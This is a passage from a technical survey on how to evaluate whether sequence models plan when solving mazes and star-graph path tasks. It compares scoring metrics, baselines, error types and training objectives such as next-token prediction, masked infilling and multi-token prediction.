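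The two methods differ most on AntMaze, a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. Few of the recorded trajectories cover the whole route, so the agent has to join parts of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching. In the Trajectory Transformer paper, Decision Transformer scores 59.2 on the smallest maze and 0 on every medium and large one. The Trajectory Transformer scores between 60 and 100, but with help from a separately trained Q-function, which estimates the future reward that follows each action. That Q-function averages 63.2 when it controls the robot by itself and 84.0 when it guides the beam search. Both the Q-function and the search contribute to this result, so it does not show that the sequence model learned to plan a route.

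Stitching is still a weakness of models that condition on a return, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it their central limitation. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), later versions address it by generating intermediate waypoints, changing how much history the model sees, or relabelling the recorded returns with Q-learning. *QHyer* (2026) conditions its model on Q-values instead. In its medium AntMaze example, the agent joins segments from three regions and reaches the goal, while an earlier Decision Transformer variant stops in the middle corridor. Many of these remedies use a source outside the sequence model to identify which routes lead to reward, so they improve the agent without making the sequence model itself a better planner.

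### Filling in a path in another order

A diffusion planner generates all the steps of a path together, rather than one at a time from start to goal. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called Diffuser, which begins with random numbers for every state and action in the plan and refines them all over many rounds. After each round, the program resets the first state to the start and the last state to the goal, and the planner fills in the rest, a technique called inpainting. In any one round, each part of the plan adjusts only to nearby parts, but over many rounds these adjustments can produce a coherent route.

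Inpainting guarantees that a plan has the right endpoints, but not that it avoids walls. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) trains on maze trajectories that cover at most four blocks, then tests on much longer routes. Some of the baselines' plans fail to connect to the start or goal, or pass through walls. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023) trains a second network to detect infeasible plans and steer sampling, which raises Diffuser's score on a large maze from 123.5 to 135.4. A plan's fixed length also causes problems. *Decision Stacks* (2023) found that an agent that kept replanning, with only the last step of each plan fixed at the goal, repeatedly approached the goal and then moved away. Its remedy was to fix more of the final steps at the goal as time passed.

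Here too, an external search can do much of the planning. *Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning* (2025) trains on sequences of 100 steps and runs a tree search over ways of joining the resulting plans. It solves every test on a giant maze that takes up to 1,000 steps to cross, compared with 68% for the best method without this search. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) also joins short plans into long ones, but changes how neighbouring pieces influence each other during refinement, and tests on new pairs of start and goal positions. The walls in these benchmarks are usually the same in training and testing, so good results show that a planner can recombine routes through a familiar maze but don't show whether it can plan in a new one.

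Discrete diffusion models apply a similar idea to tokens. They start with a path of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion* (2025) tests this on a 41 by 41 grid, but its prompts include a series of cells that the path must visit, so part of the route is already settled. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, recorded the order in which a model filled in paths on the star-shaped graphs that Bachmann and Nagarajan used. It generally worked backwards from the goal, where each node has only one possible predecessor, and so reached the fork after filling in the rest of the path. On graphs with a fork at each end, it started in the middle and worked outwards. A model that writes from left to right has to choose a branch before writing any of the path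 beyond the fork.

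## Scoring rollouts and reading the errors

A path through a maze can cross a wall, end in the wrong cell, be longer than necessary, or have several of these faults at once. Most of the common scores don't measure at least one of these faults, so two models with nearly the same score may behave quite differently.

### What each score requires

Let *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ be the cells of a rollout in a maze with start *s* and goal *g*. Let *d* be the number of moves on a shortest path from *s* to *g*, and let *r*\* be the solution stored with the maze. The four basic scores have these conditions:

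```
exact match     r = r*
valid path      every step joins two connected cells
goal reached    the last cell is g
optimal path    valid, starts at s, ends at g, and n - 1 = d
```

A model's score on each condition is the share of test mazes on which its rollout meets that condition. Every exact match is an optimal path, and every optimal path is valid and reaches the goal. But a rollout can be valid without reaching the goal, for example if it stops early after two legal moves, or reach the goal without being valid, for example if it jumps straight there from the start.

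Benchmarks differ in which faults they penalize. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) is a benchmark for models that solve mazes by generating a video. Its success rate depends only on whether the path ends in the goal region, while its exact-match score fails a path for a single step away from the optimal one. *MMGR* (2025), which covers generated images as well as videos, records wall crossings as a separate failure, so paths that reach the goal by crossing walls are still flagged.

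Exact match and optimal path give the same score in an acyclic maze, but in a maze with loops, exact match can reject a path that is as short as the stored one. Nolte and colleagues drew some of the failures of a model that scored 95.2% on 20 by 20 mazes with randomly placed walls, and two of those paths were as short as the stored ones. About half of the model's failures were too malformed to draw. Its 4.8% failure rate therefore overstates how often it took a wrong turn.

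An optimality score also counts a path as a failure when it reaches the goal but is longer than necessary. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) examines all 36 failures in six runs of 1,000 hard mazes each. Three were timeouts, and 31 were paths that reached the goal but were too long, 22 of them by only two moves. (Two is the smallest possible excess, since any two routes between the same cells of a grid differ by an even number of moves.) In those 31 cases, the models could evidently find a route to the goal but made mistakes in comparing route lengths. Such failures are very different from a walk into a dead end as evidence of whether a model works out where branches lead.

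### Many samples and long paths

Lehnert and colleagues' 64-sample score, any-optimal-64, is much easier to pass. It requires only one optimal path among the samples, regardless of the search trace before the path. A model whose rollouts each succeed independently with probability *q* = 5% would pass with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

The calculation also assumes that every maze has the same *q*. Suppose instead that the model succeeds 10% of the time on half of the mazes and never on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but it now passes on only about 50% of the mazes. Readers therefore can't calculate the success rate of a single rollout from an any-of-64 score, so papers should report both. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) reports both the share of individual generated videos that solve a maze and the share of mazes for which its method finds at least one correct video.

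Any-of-64 scoring needs a correct solution or a checker to identify the successful rollout. Having the model itself choose the rollout is a harder test. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network that assigns a number, the energy, to each of its candidate solutions. They keep the candidate with the lowest energy, so a correct path counts only if the network ranks it first.

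Success weighted by cost, or SWC, gives partial credit for long paths. For *N* mazes, let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the model solved maze *i* and 0 otherwise, let *l*ᵢ be the cost of its path, here the number of moves, and let *l*ᵢ\* be the lowest possible cost. Then

SWC = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ × *l*ᵢ\* / max(*l*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ\*)

Its forerunner is success weighted by path length, which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended as the main measure for robots and simulated agents that navigate buildings. *SmallPlan* (2025), a paper on robot path planning, repeats an example that shows a weakness in this measure. An agent that takes the optimal path half of the time and fails otherwise scores 0.5, the same as an agent that always arrives but takes a path twice as long as necessary. In a maze, the second agent might be walking into dead ends and back out again, which requires no foresight. On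 a route of 23 moves, a detour into a dead end three cells deep adds six moves, and the agent still scores 0.79.

Lehnert and colleagues compute SWC from the best of the 64 samples, so it is generous in the same way as their other criterion. Their results on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban show that the choice of score can change which model ranks higher. A network with about 750 million parameters, trained without search traces, solved 96.5% of the puzzles, 92.2% of them optimally, for an SWC of 0.958. The much smaller Searchformer solved 95.5%, with 93.7% optimal and an SWC of 0.953. The large network is ahead on puzzles solved and SWC but behind on optimal solutions, although all three differences are small enough to be noise.

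### Two models on 6 by 6 mazes

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained many small transformers and chose two to study closely. The first, "hallway", has six layers and about 1.2 million parameters, and was trained only on mazes without forks. The second, "jirpy", has twelve layers and about 9.6 million parameters, and was trained on mazes of varying sizes with several forks.

The appendix of their paper swaps the two parameter counts, apparently by mistake. A transformer of this type has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, excluding embeddings. The widths listed in the appendix, 128 for hallway and 256 for jirpy, give 1.2 million and 9.4 million parameters, which fits the main text. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster on the same models by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, also agrees with the main text.

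Each model produced one greedy rollout for each of 256 held-out mazes. The table gives the results on 6 by 6 mazes generated by depth-first search. In the lower six rows, the model had to predict only one token.

| Test | hallway | jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 24.2% | 82.4% |
| Valid path | 37.5% | 84.0% |
| Goal reached | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| Start cell, after the path-opening marker | 100.0% | 100.0% |
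| First move | 67.2% | 86.7% |
| Random path token | 90.2% | 98.0% |
| Random path token, endpoints excluded | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Goal cell, at the end of the path | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| End-of-path marker | 100.0% | 99.6% |

The last cell was the goal in 99.2% of jirpy's rollouts, but only 84.0% were valid, so at least 15.2% reached the goal illegally. Scoring only the last cell would count these as successes. The true share is higher if any valid rollouts ended elsewhere. For hallway, the same subtraction gives at least 57%.

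Jirpy failed to match the solution in 45 of the 256 mazes. In at least 39 of those, it crossed a wall and still finished at the goal. Only four of the failures were valid paths. At most two rollouts missed the goal, so at least two of these four must have gone into a dead end, come back out and then reached the goal. Jirpy can evidently backtrack, but it rarely does.

On mazes with a few added loops, jirpy's scores were 70.7% exact, 87.1% valid and 100% goal reached. Since every rollout reached the goal, 87.1% of them were legal routes from start to goal. The share of optimal paths must lie between 70.7% and 87.1%, and the published scores don't narrow that range.

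All of these figures carry sampling error. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* mazes, an approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 82.4% on 256 mazes, the interval is about 5 points either way, or roughly 78% to 87%. That is easily narrow enough to separate jirpy from hallway, but a rival model that scored 79% could be just as good. Halving the interval would take four times as many mazes. The interval covers only the random variation from choosing test mazes. Retraining the same network from a different random start could move the score further, and testing on more mazes would not measure that effect.

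### Why the average token is misleading

For the single-token tests, Ivanitskiy and colleagues used teacher forcing and checked whether the model's most probable next token was the right one.

Both models are weakest on the first move. Jirpy gets it right 86.7% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a random token of the path. The first move is harder because there is usually more than one direction to choose from. Even in a corridor cell, a path can start in either direction, but a path already passing through the cell can only continue forward. Most tokens in a path are corridor cells that the path is passing through, so accuracy on a random token mostly measures how well the model follows corridors.

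A model that predicts 98% of tokens correctly may complete far fewer than 98% of paths, depending on how its errors are distributed. If a path has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability 0.98, it completes the whole path with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If every such path contains one fork where the model is right 60% of the time, and it makes no other mistakes, its average is still 98% but it completes only 60% of the paths. If it instead fails at every token in 2% of the mazes and makes no mistakes in the others, its average is again 98%, and it completes 98% of the paths.

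The corridor-follower from the first section is a more extreme example. Under teacher forcing, it would get 91% of the moves right on average on the 6 by 6 maze described there, but it completes that path only one time in sixteen.

Nolte and colleagues found a gap of this kind. One of their training variants reached 73% accuracy per token on 10 by 10 mazes but completed fewer than 4% of the paths. The two scores were close for their standard next-token model, at 46.0% per token and 45.2% for whole paths on 10 by 10 depth-first mazes. For that model, they compared generated paths with the solution token by token, without supplying a correct beginning, so a rollout that turned the wrong way at the start would match almost nothing afterwards. A rollout that skips one cell can also score very low under this method, because everything after the gap is out of step. A figure for "token accuracy"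 is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states how it was measured.

The fraction of correct decisions at forks is a better measure of planning because it leaves out the corridor moves that inflate the average. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* lists this fraction among its proposed metrics. The first-move test is similar, but it covers only one fork per maze and includes some starts with a single exit.

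Most of jirpy's failures seem to come from the first move. Jirpy got this move wrong in 34 of 256 tests, and 45 of its rollouts failed. If the tests and rollouts used the same mazes, about three quarters of the failures began with a wrong first move, and jirpy completed 95% of the paths it began correctly. Hallway completed only 36% of the paths it began correctly, so many of its failures happened later.

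The single-token tests cannot show what either model does after a wrong turn, because the prompt always contains a correct path. Most of jirpy's wall crossings probably happen after such a turn. Its training paths never crossed a wall, never returned to a cell and always ended at the goal, and a model in a dead end has to break at least one of these patterns. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show examples in which the models reach a dead end and then pass through the wall to the goal. Three other results fit this explanation: jirpy scored 99.2% on tokens inside the path, probes could read the walls from its activations, and its paths on 7 by 7 mazes nearly always ended at the goal although most were invalid. The published figures do not link individual wrong turns to individual wall crossings, so this explanation is still a guess.

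### Baselines

A score is evidence of planning only if it beats the score a procedure without planning would get on the same mazes. Three simple procedures of this kind are worth running.

Random choice at forks is the baseline for single decisions. It is right half the time at a fork with two branches, but the rate is higher for first moves because some starts have only one exit. The 6 by 6 example maze has six dead ends, 26 corridor cells and four junctions with three exits, so a random exit from a random start is correct 56% of the time. If that maze is typical, hallway's 67.2% on first moves is not far above guessing, while jirpy's 86.7% is well above it.

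For whole paths, the natural baseline is to follow corridors and guess at each fork. On the example maze, this completes 26% of paths, averaged over all 1,260 choices of start and goal. Hallway's exact-match score is about the same, at 24.2%, although its failures include crossing walls, which a corridor-follower never does. Jirpy's score of 82.4% is more than three times as high. On 6 by 6 forkless mazes, hallway matched only 38.3% of the solutions, while a corridor-follower would solve at least half. Hallway was trained only on forkless mazes, so its low score reflects a failure to stay between walls more than a failure to plan.

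Ivanitskiy and colleagues plotted both models against this baseline for paths of different lengths. Jirpy's success rate stayed roughly constant as paths grew longer, but so did the baseline's. Depth-first mazes have long corridors, so a long path need not contain many more forks than a short one. Jirpy had a higher success rate than the baseline, but the constancy of that rate adds little evidence of planning.

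The third baseline is the rule of always moving toward the goal. A version that also moves through walls reaches the goal every time, so jirpy's 99.2% for goals reached is slightly below the score of a rule that ignores the walls. Validity alone is no better as a test, because a corridor-follower scores 100% on it. The baselines are low enough to be worth beating only when the score requires a rollout to be valid and reach the goal.

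The baselines also need the same number of attempts as the model, because repeated guessing raises their scores too. A model can beat every baseline on average and still follow one baseline's rule at most of the forks. The most informative comparison uses only the forks where heading toward the goal picks the wrong branch, since a model that relies on that rule would fail at nearly all of them.

### What to test after each kind of error

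One mistake often leads to another, so it helps to classify a rollout by its first error. If a model takes the wrong branch and then jumps through a wall, the wrong branch is the error relevant to planning. Someone counting only wall crossings would classify the same rollout as a failure to learn where the walls are.

| First error | What it suggests | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Wall crossing on the correct path | The model misreads the connections, or the format is unfamiliar | Shuffle the connection list and see whether it crosses at the same place |
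| Wrong branch | It did not work out where the branches lead, or did so unreliably | Read the probabilities at the fork, then lengthen or shorten the dead end |
| Loop | It loses track of where it has been, or is exploring | Shorten the loop, and check whether it tries a new branch on each return |
| Early stop | It does not recognize the goal, or ends at a familiar length | Block the end-of-path marker and see whether it continues to the goal |
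| Jump to goal | Ending at the goal is a stronger habit than respecting walls | Place the goal just behind a wall, with a short detour around it |

Loops are the most ambiguous type of error. *MazeEval* (2025), a benchmark in which language models move through a maze step by step, ends an attempt when the model has returned to the same cell more than ten times. It interprets these failures as a sign of either poor spatial memory or systematic exploration, which would lead to opposite conclusions about planning. The order in which the model tries the branches should help distinguish the two.

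Besides stopping too early, a rollout can run past the goal. Researchers who study navigation in buildings detect this with a second success rate, which counts an attempt if the agent comes close enough to the goal at any time. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), a large gap between this rate and the ordinary one indicates that the agent has trouble learning when to stop. An agent that stops too early fails on both rates. In a text maze, the equivalent check is whether the goal's token appears anywhere in the path.

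*Video Models Reason Early* includes a version of the test for jumps. In its "decoy" mazes, the goal is one cell from the start with a lake in between, so the legal route is a detour of four or five steps. The video models often went straight through the lake, although they could complete legal routes of that length in other mazes. A more direct test for jirpy would be to supply the beginning of a path that legally enters a dead end and let the model continue. If it jumps to the goal from there, but stays within the walls when the supplied beginning is correct, then its wrong turns cause its wall crossings.

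## How the training objective affects the first turn

Most of jirpy's failures seem to begin with a wrong first move, partly because there is usually more than one direction to choose from at that point. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that next-token training adds a second difficulty, because it can make the rest of a path so easy to predict that a model never learns to choose the right first move.

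### A star with five arms

The test graph is a star, with several arms that extend from a central start node and never branch or meet. The goal is at the end of one arm. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model writes the path between them. Every graph has new random labels, so the model can't infer a node's position from its label.

```
        → 23 → 71 →  8 → 40
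        → 56 → 12 → 95 →  3
   17   → 88 → 30 → 64 → 51
        →  5 → 77 → 19 → 62   (goal)
        → 41 →  9 → 86 → 34
```

The answer here is 17, 5, 77, 19, 62. Under teacher forcing, the model is given 5 when it predicts 77. Only one edge in the list leads out of 5, so the model can find that edge and copy its other end. The same lookup gives 19 from 77 and 62 from 19, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

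Only the move from 17 to 5 depends on where the goal is. A model that guesses among the five arms and then uses the lookup gets 80% of the moves right under teacher forcing but completes only 20% of the paths.

Further training may not correct the guess. The model can choose 5 reliably by tracing back from 62 to 19, then to 77, then to 5. If it had to produce 19 and 77 from the prompt alone, it would learn part of that trace from each. But once the lookup predicts them almost perfectly, they contribute almost nothing more to training, so the model has to learn the whole trace from the first move. If it gets two of the three steps right and one wrong, it ends up at an unrelated node and predicts no better than if it had gotten every step wrong. With ten candidate operations for each step, only one of the 1,000 combinations would reduce the error.

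Bachmann and Nagarajan generalize this into a proposition that learning from the first token alone takes time exponential in the number of steps. They concede that the star may violate one of the proposition's assumptions. Every backward step is the same operation, so a network inclined to reuse operations would have only ten possibilities to try.

They trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs of each shape. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. These are the results for five arms and paths of five nodes:

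| Training and test | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, whole path correct | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Standard training, follows an arm chosen at random | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Training on reversed paths | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Teacherless training | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The standard models fit their training graphs perfectly but performed at chance on new ones, scoring about 49% with two arms and between 8% and 10% with ten. When given a random neighbour of the start, the models followed that neighbour's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

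Reversed training makes the model write the path from the goal back to the start, which never involves a choice. Teacherless training replaces the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens, so the model can't use the lookup and has to work out every node from the prompt. The two models that failed under teacherless training could not fit even the training graphs. GPT-2 Large also failed when the arms were long, scoring 0% with two arms and paths of 20 nodes.

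In another experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained to predict only the first node, without the rest of the path, and it scored 18.9%. The model therefore fails to learn the first choice even without the shortcut. The shortcut does harm by letting the model predict later tokens without learning the intermediate steps that those tokens could have taught.

### Accumulated errors and unlearned choices

A more familiar criticism of autoregressive models is that small errors accumulate during generation. If a model gets 1% of tokens wrong, an answer of 200 tokens contains at least one mistake 87% of the time. Such a model has still learned the right choice at every step, whereas the star model has not learned to choose the first move and makes its error there however short the path is.

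Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish a failure to learn the first choice from an accumulation of errors by supplying the correct first node and letting the model generate the rest. If the model chooses the first node at chance but completes nearly every path once given the correct one, it never learned the choice. If its score falls steadily as paths get longer, errors are accumulating. Their small transformer's score barely dropped, even on paths of length 40. Teacher forcing could not separate the two failures because it also corrects the model at every later step.

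They add that a program that checks the output and backtracks can repair accumulated errors, but not the model's failure to learn which arm to choose. This is true only in a limited sense, since a program that tried all five arms would solve every star, although the program, not the model, would then be choosing the arm.

The same measurement works on mazes. By the earlier estimate, jirpy completed nearly all the paths it began correctly. Its failures therefore seem to come more from the first choice than from accumulated errors, although its first moves were far better than chance. Hallway failed on most of the paths it began correctly, so it also had other problems.

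### Forks along the path

Mazes contain the same shortcut. In a corridor, the next cell is the neighbour that the path did not just come from, and this rule predicts most moves in a typical path. At a fork, teacher forcing gives the model the path so far but not the correct branch, so every fork gives the model some training in choosing.

The forks also differ in difficulty. At a fork two cells from the goal, the model needs to look only two cells ahead, and what it learns there may help at forks further away. A training set of same-sized stars has no such easy cases. Mazes are harder in one respect, because a walk back from the goal can meet forks too. Reversing the path should therefore help less in a maze than in a star.

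Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra forks directly in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. On stars with two arms and five-node paths, the accuracy of next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. When they replaced the star with a binary tree, which forks at every node before the end of the path, next-token training began to work, and it improved with more data and larger models. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports a similar result for a planning task built on one fixed graph, where next-token accuracy rose from 46% to 78% across the training-set sizes tested.

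Models trained on next-token prediction can solve 5 by 5 mazes perfectly, so the strongest form of the argument, in which the first choice stays at chance, does not hold for mazes. Next-token training could still be a poor way to learn the choices in larger mazes.

### Masking parts of the path

Nolte and colleagues compared next-token training with an objective called MLM-U, which keeps the maze visible, hides a random part of the solution path, and trains the model to fill in that part. The hidden share is chosen at random each time, from none of the path to all of it, so the model sometimes fills a one-cell gap between two visible cells and sometimes produces nearly the whole route. The MLM-U model predicts forwards and backwards in training, but when tested it writes the path from start to goal, one token at a time, like the next-token model.

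They trained on 100,000 mazes of each kind and tested on 2,000 others. The table gives exact-match accuracy.

| Mazes and training | Parameters | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first, next-token | 8 million | 100% | 45.2% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Depth-first, MLM-U | 8 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Random walls, next-token | 15 million | – | 93.6% | – | 39.0% | 13.3% |
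| Random walls, next-token | 175 million | – | 94.9% | – | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| Random walls, next-token with search traces | 175 million | – | 98.5% | – | 90.4% | 70.2% |
| Random walls, MLM-U | 8 million | – | 98.5% | – | 95.2% | 85.5% |

MLM-U also needed less data, solving 5 by 5 and 10 by 10 mazes after training on 25,000 examples. Next-token training needed all 100,000 examples to solve the 5 by 5 mazes and never reached 50% accuracy on the 10 by 10 ones. On 20 by 20 depth-first mazes, enlarging the MLM-U model from 3 to 8 million parameters raised its accuracy from 85% to 100%. Enlarging the next-token model from 3 to 25 million parameters improved its much lower accuracy by 43% in relative terms.

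The reduction in computing time is less certain. On 5 by 5 mazes, MLM-U converged in fewer than half as many passes through the data as next-token training. The paper reports that each MLM-U pass takes 7% longer, which makes MLM-U about twice as fast overall. But the running times it lists for the same number of passes, 13.7 hours for next-token training and 17.7 for MLM-U, imply that each pass takes 29% longer and that MLM-U is about 1.7 times as fast.

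On 10 by 10 mazes, the next-token model's token and whole-path scores were almost equal, so its failed paths matched very little of the solution, which suggests that they usually went wrong at or near the first move. Its failures on 30 by 30 mazes were more varied. Many of the paths that Nolte and colleagues drew turned back on themselves, crossed walls or ended in the wrong place. A model that has failed only to learn the first choice in a star graph also ends in the wrong place, but it follows real edges and doesn't turn back.

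The comparison with search traces is striking because the MLM-U model is about a twentieth of the size and was trained without them. It is also the less controlled comparison, because all the next-token figures for mazes with random walls come from Lehnert and colleagues, who used a different training set-up. The comparison shows that a model can do well on these mazes without search traces, but not how much of the difference comes from the objective.

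MLM-U may not work by forcing the model to look ahead. Nolte and colleagues tried hiding everything after a random point in the path, which also requires prediction many steps ahead but never shows the model any later cells. This variant, described in the previous section, completed fewer than 4% of the paths on 10 by 10 mazes with random walls. The short gaps in MLM-U, with visible cells on both sides, may matter because each one is a small maze. Random masking also turns each maze into many different exercises. The next-token model repeated the same exercises for up to 3,000 passes and learned its training mazes faster than the MLM-U model did, but its accuracy on new 10 by 10 mazes stalled below 50%. Training a next-token model on a constant supply of new mazes would show how much of the difference in accuracy between the two models is due to repetition.

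The advantage seems to come from how the model trains, not from writing several cells at once. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) trained a similar masked model, with 6 million parameters, on 48,000 mazes of the same 10 by 10 kind. That model was most accurate when it filled in one token at a time.

### Making the star learnable

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) repeated the star experiment and also found chance-level accuracy. Explanations for the failure differ. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small decoder-only transformers on new graphs throughout, so the models could not memorize a fixed set. Standard training still failed, even on stars with nine nodes, but several small changes made the task learnable.

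One change hid some of the correct earlier nodes during training, or replaced them with random ones, which made the lookup unreliable. Two other changes left the lookup intact. In the first, the prompt gave a random node on the correct arm instead of the node at its end. If that node is 77 in the five-armed example, a single backward step gives 5, so the model can learn longer traces from easy cases like this. In the second, the training graphs had arms of different lengths. Both worked on small graphs, so the shortcut is not enough by itself to prevent learning. Frydenlund concludes that the model needs to practise parts of the problem, which stars of a single size don't allow. Mazes provide this practice, which is consistent with the better results on trees and small mazes.

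In another experiment, the models had to write out the first node of each arm together with the node at its end before giving the path. They learned to find the first nodes and the end nodes but not to match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching them requires following an arm without writing down the nodes in between, but not choosing between arms. Frydenlund takes this as a sign that the difficulty is in reconstructing the arm, not in planning. But if planning means working out where branches lead, following an arm internally is most of what planning requires here, so the result locates the difficulty more precisely without showing that it is separate from planning.

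These remedies all stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous. They also depended on the data. With a fixed training set and 100 possible labels, as in the original experiment, naming a random node on the arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that teacherless training is also unreliable.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes only the training text, inserting pieces of the later path earlier than they would normally appear. On star graphs with two arms and ten-node paths, one version could solve the task by first generating its own intermediate goal. Part of the later route is then already in the text when the model makes its first move, so it no longer has to trace a long path internally to choose that move.

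### Predicting further ahead

Multi-token prediction keeps teacher forcing but adds output heads that predict the tokens two or more places ahead. In the five-armed star, the second head has to predict 77 when the model has seen only 17. The lookup does not work here because it requires 5, the token between them. The extra heads are used only in training, and the model still generates its path one token at a time.

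Huang and colleagues trained a model on 500,000 graphs to predict one extra token, and it reached 100% on the two-armed stars where next-token training stayed at 50%. They explain this mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer and three-node paths, where the token two places ahead is the goal given in the prompt. The extra head trains the first layer to attend to the goal, without depending on the second layer. The second layer can then learn to find the node just before the goal. With next-token training, the signals for the two layers are entangled, so neither layer gets a clear one. The proof covers only this small case, but a standard eight-layer transformer trained on five-armed stars showed the same backward pattern of attention.

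However, multi-token prediction does not always work. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model with four heads failed on star graphs with five arms and length five. A model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them all.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a small network alongside the transformer to predict the transformer's future activations instead of future tokens. The network takes the next token and the transformer's final-layer activations at the current position, and predicts the final-layer activations at the next position. This encourages the transformer to keep the information it will need later in its current activations, instead of looking it up later. The small network is not needed for generation. With the original 200,000 graphs and 100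 labels, the method solved close to 100% of stars of three shapes, the largest with seven arms and paths of seven nodes. Multi-token prediction did not solve all three.

The training data complicate comparisons between these methods. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), which adds a second network that reads the sequence backwards, outperformed its baselines on every star graph tested. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) also tested its method on star graphs. According to Teoh and colleagues, both papers used 50 labels and generated new graphs throughout training. When Teoh and colleagues retested the Belief State Transformer on the original, harder data, it began to fail on the largest star. Frydenlund argues that the star task is too sensitive to such details to be a good test of new methods.

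It also favors methods that look a fixed distance ahead. Teoh and colleagues set the distance so that the goal was always within range of the start, which is easy when every path has the same length, but routes through a maze vary from one move to dozens. Their test on taxi routes through Manhattan is closer to a maze in this respect, although the street map never changes and the model can store it in its weights. After next-token training, 97.0% of generated routes between new pairs of endpoints were valid, compared with 98.7% for latent prediction. When random legal detours replaced most of the model's choices, the figures were 85% and 95%. Multi-token prediction also scored 95%, so this benefit is not specific to latent prediction.

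### Objective, data or architecture

A failed rollout shows that a trained model did not find the route, but several faults could cause the same wrong turn. To attribute the failure to the objective, researchers need to show that the same architecture succeeds on the same data under another objective. GPT-2 Large does so on the five-armed star, both with reversed paths and with teacherless training. The reversed-path result is weaker evidence because each backward step needs only a lookup. In teacherless training, the model found the first node without seeing the rest of the path, so the architecture can trace the whole path internally.

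The architecture still contributes to the difficulty. In a decoder-only transformer, each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the model needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first in the list. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm in order but still mixed the arms together, models trained with standard next-token prediction learned the task on small star graphs. A shuffled list of maze connections poses the same problem.

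The MLM-U model has a separate encoder that can read the maze in both directions, while the next-token model on depth-first mazes was decoder-only. Nolte and colleagues also tried next-token training with the encoder and got worse results, so the encoder alone does not explain the gap. They did not report results for MLM-U with a decoder-only model, so it is unclear whether the objective would work as well without the encoder.

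Low numerical precision can cause errors that look like a failure to plan. Models trained with MLM-U solved only 40% of 30 by 30 depth-first mazes when the part of the network that encodes token positions used 16-bit precision, compared with 93.8% at 32-bit precision. On training mazes, the low-precision models generally followed the correct route but skipped some cells and repeated others. An exact-match score counted those paths as failures even where the model had chosen the right branches.

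## Testing the model on altered and larger mazes

A model that plans should change its route when an edit to the maze blocks the old one, and keep its route when the edit makes no difference. Researchers can test this with pairs of nearly identical mazes. The two prompts differ only in the edit, so any difference between their greedy rollouts must come from it. If the mazes have different answers, a model that ignores the edit will fail at least one of them.

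### One edit at a time

Maze A below is the 3 by 3 example from the section on tokens. Mazes B and C each close one of maze A's connections and open a new one.

```
      A                  B                  C
+---+---+---+      +---+---+---+      +---+---+---+
| S         |      | S         |      | S         |
+---+   +   +      +---+   +   +      +---+   +   +
|       |   |      |       |   |      |       |   |
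+   +---+   +      +---+---+   +      +   +---+---+
|     G |   |      |     G     |      |     G     |
+---+---+---+      +---+---+---+      +---+---+---+
```

All three mazes have eight connections, no loops and a solution of five moves. The only fork on each solution is the cell to the right of S, and both of its branches begin the same way in every version. With the connections listed in the same order, the prompt for B differs from A's in two tokens, and the prompt for C differs from A's in one. These are the moves that different rules would make at the fork:

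| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out where the branches lead | down | right | down |
| Move toward the goal, ignoring walls | down | down | down |
| Go right if the goal connects to the cell on its right | down | right | right |

Comparing A and B detects a model that always heads for the goal, but not one that has learned to react to one particular connection. Detecting the second kind requires C, which has the same new connection as B, but the right-hand branch is now a dead end. A real test needs a larger lattice, because a model could have memorized every 3 by 3 maze.

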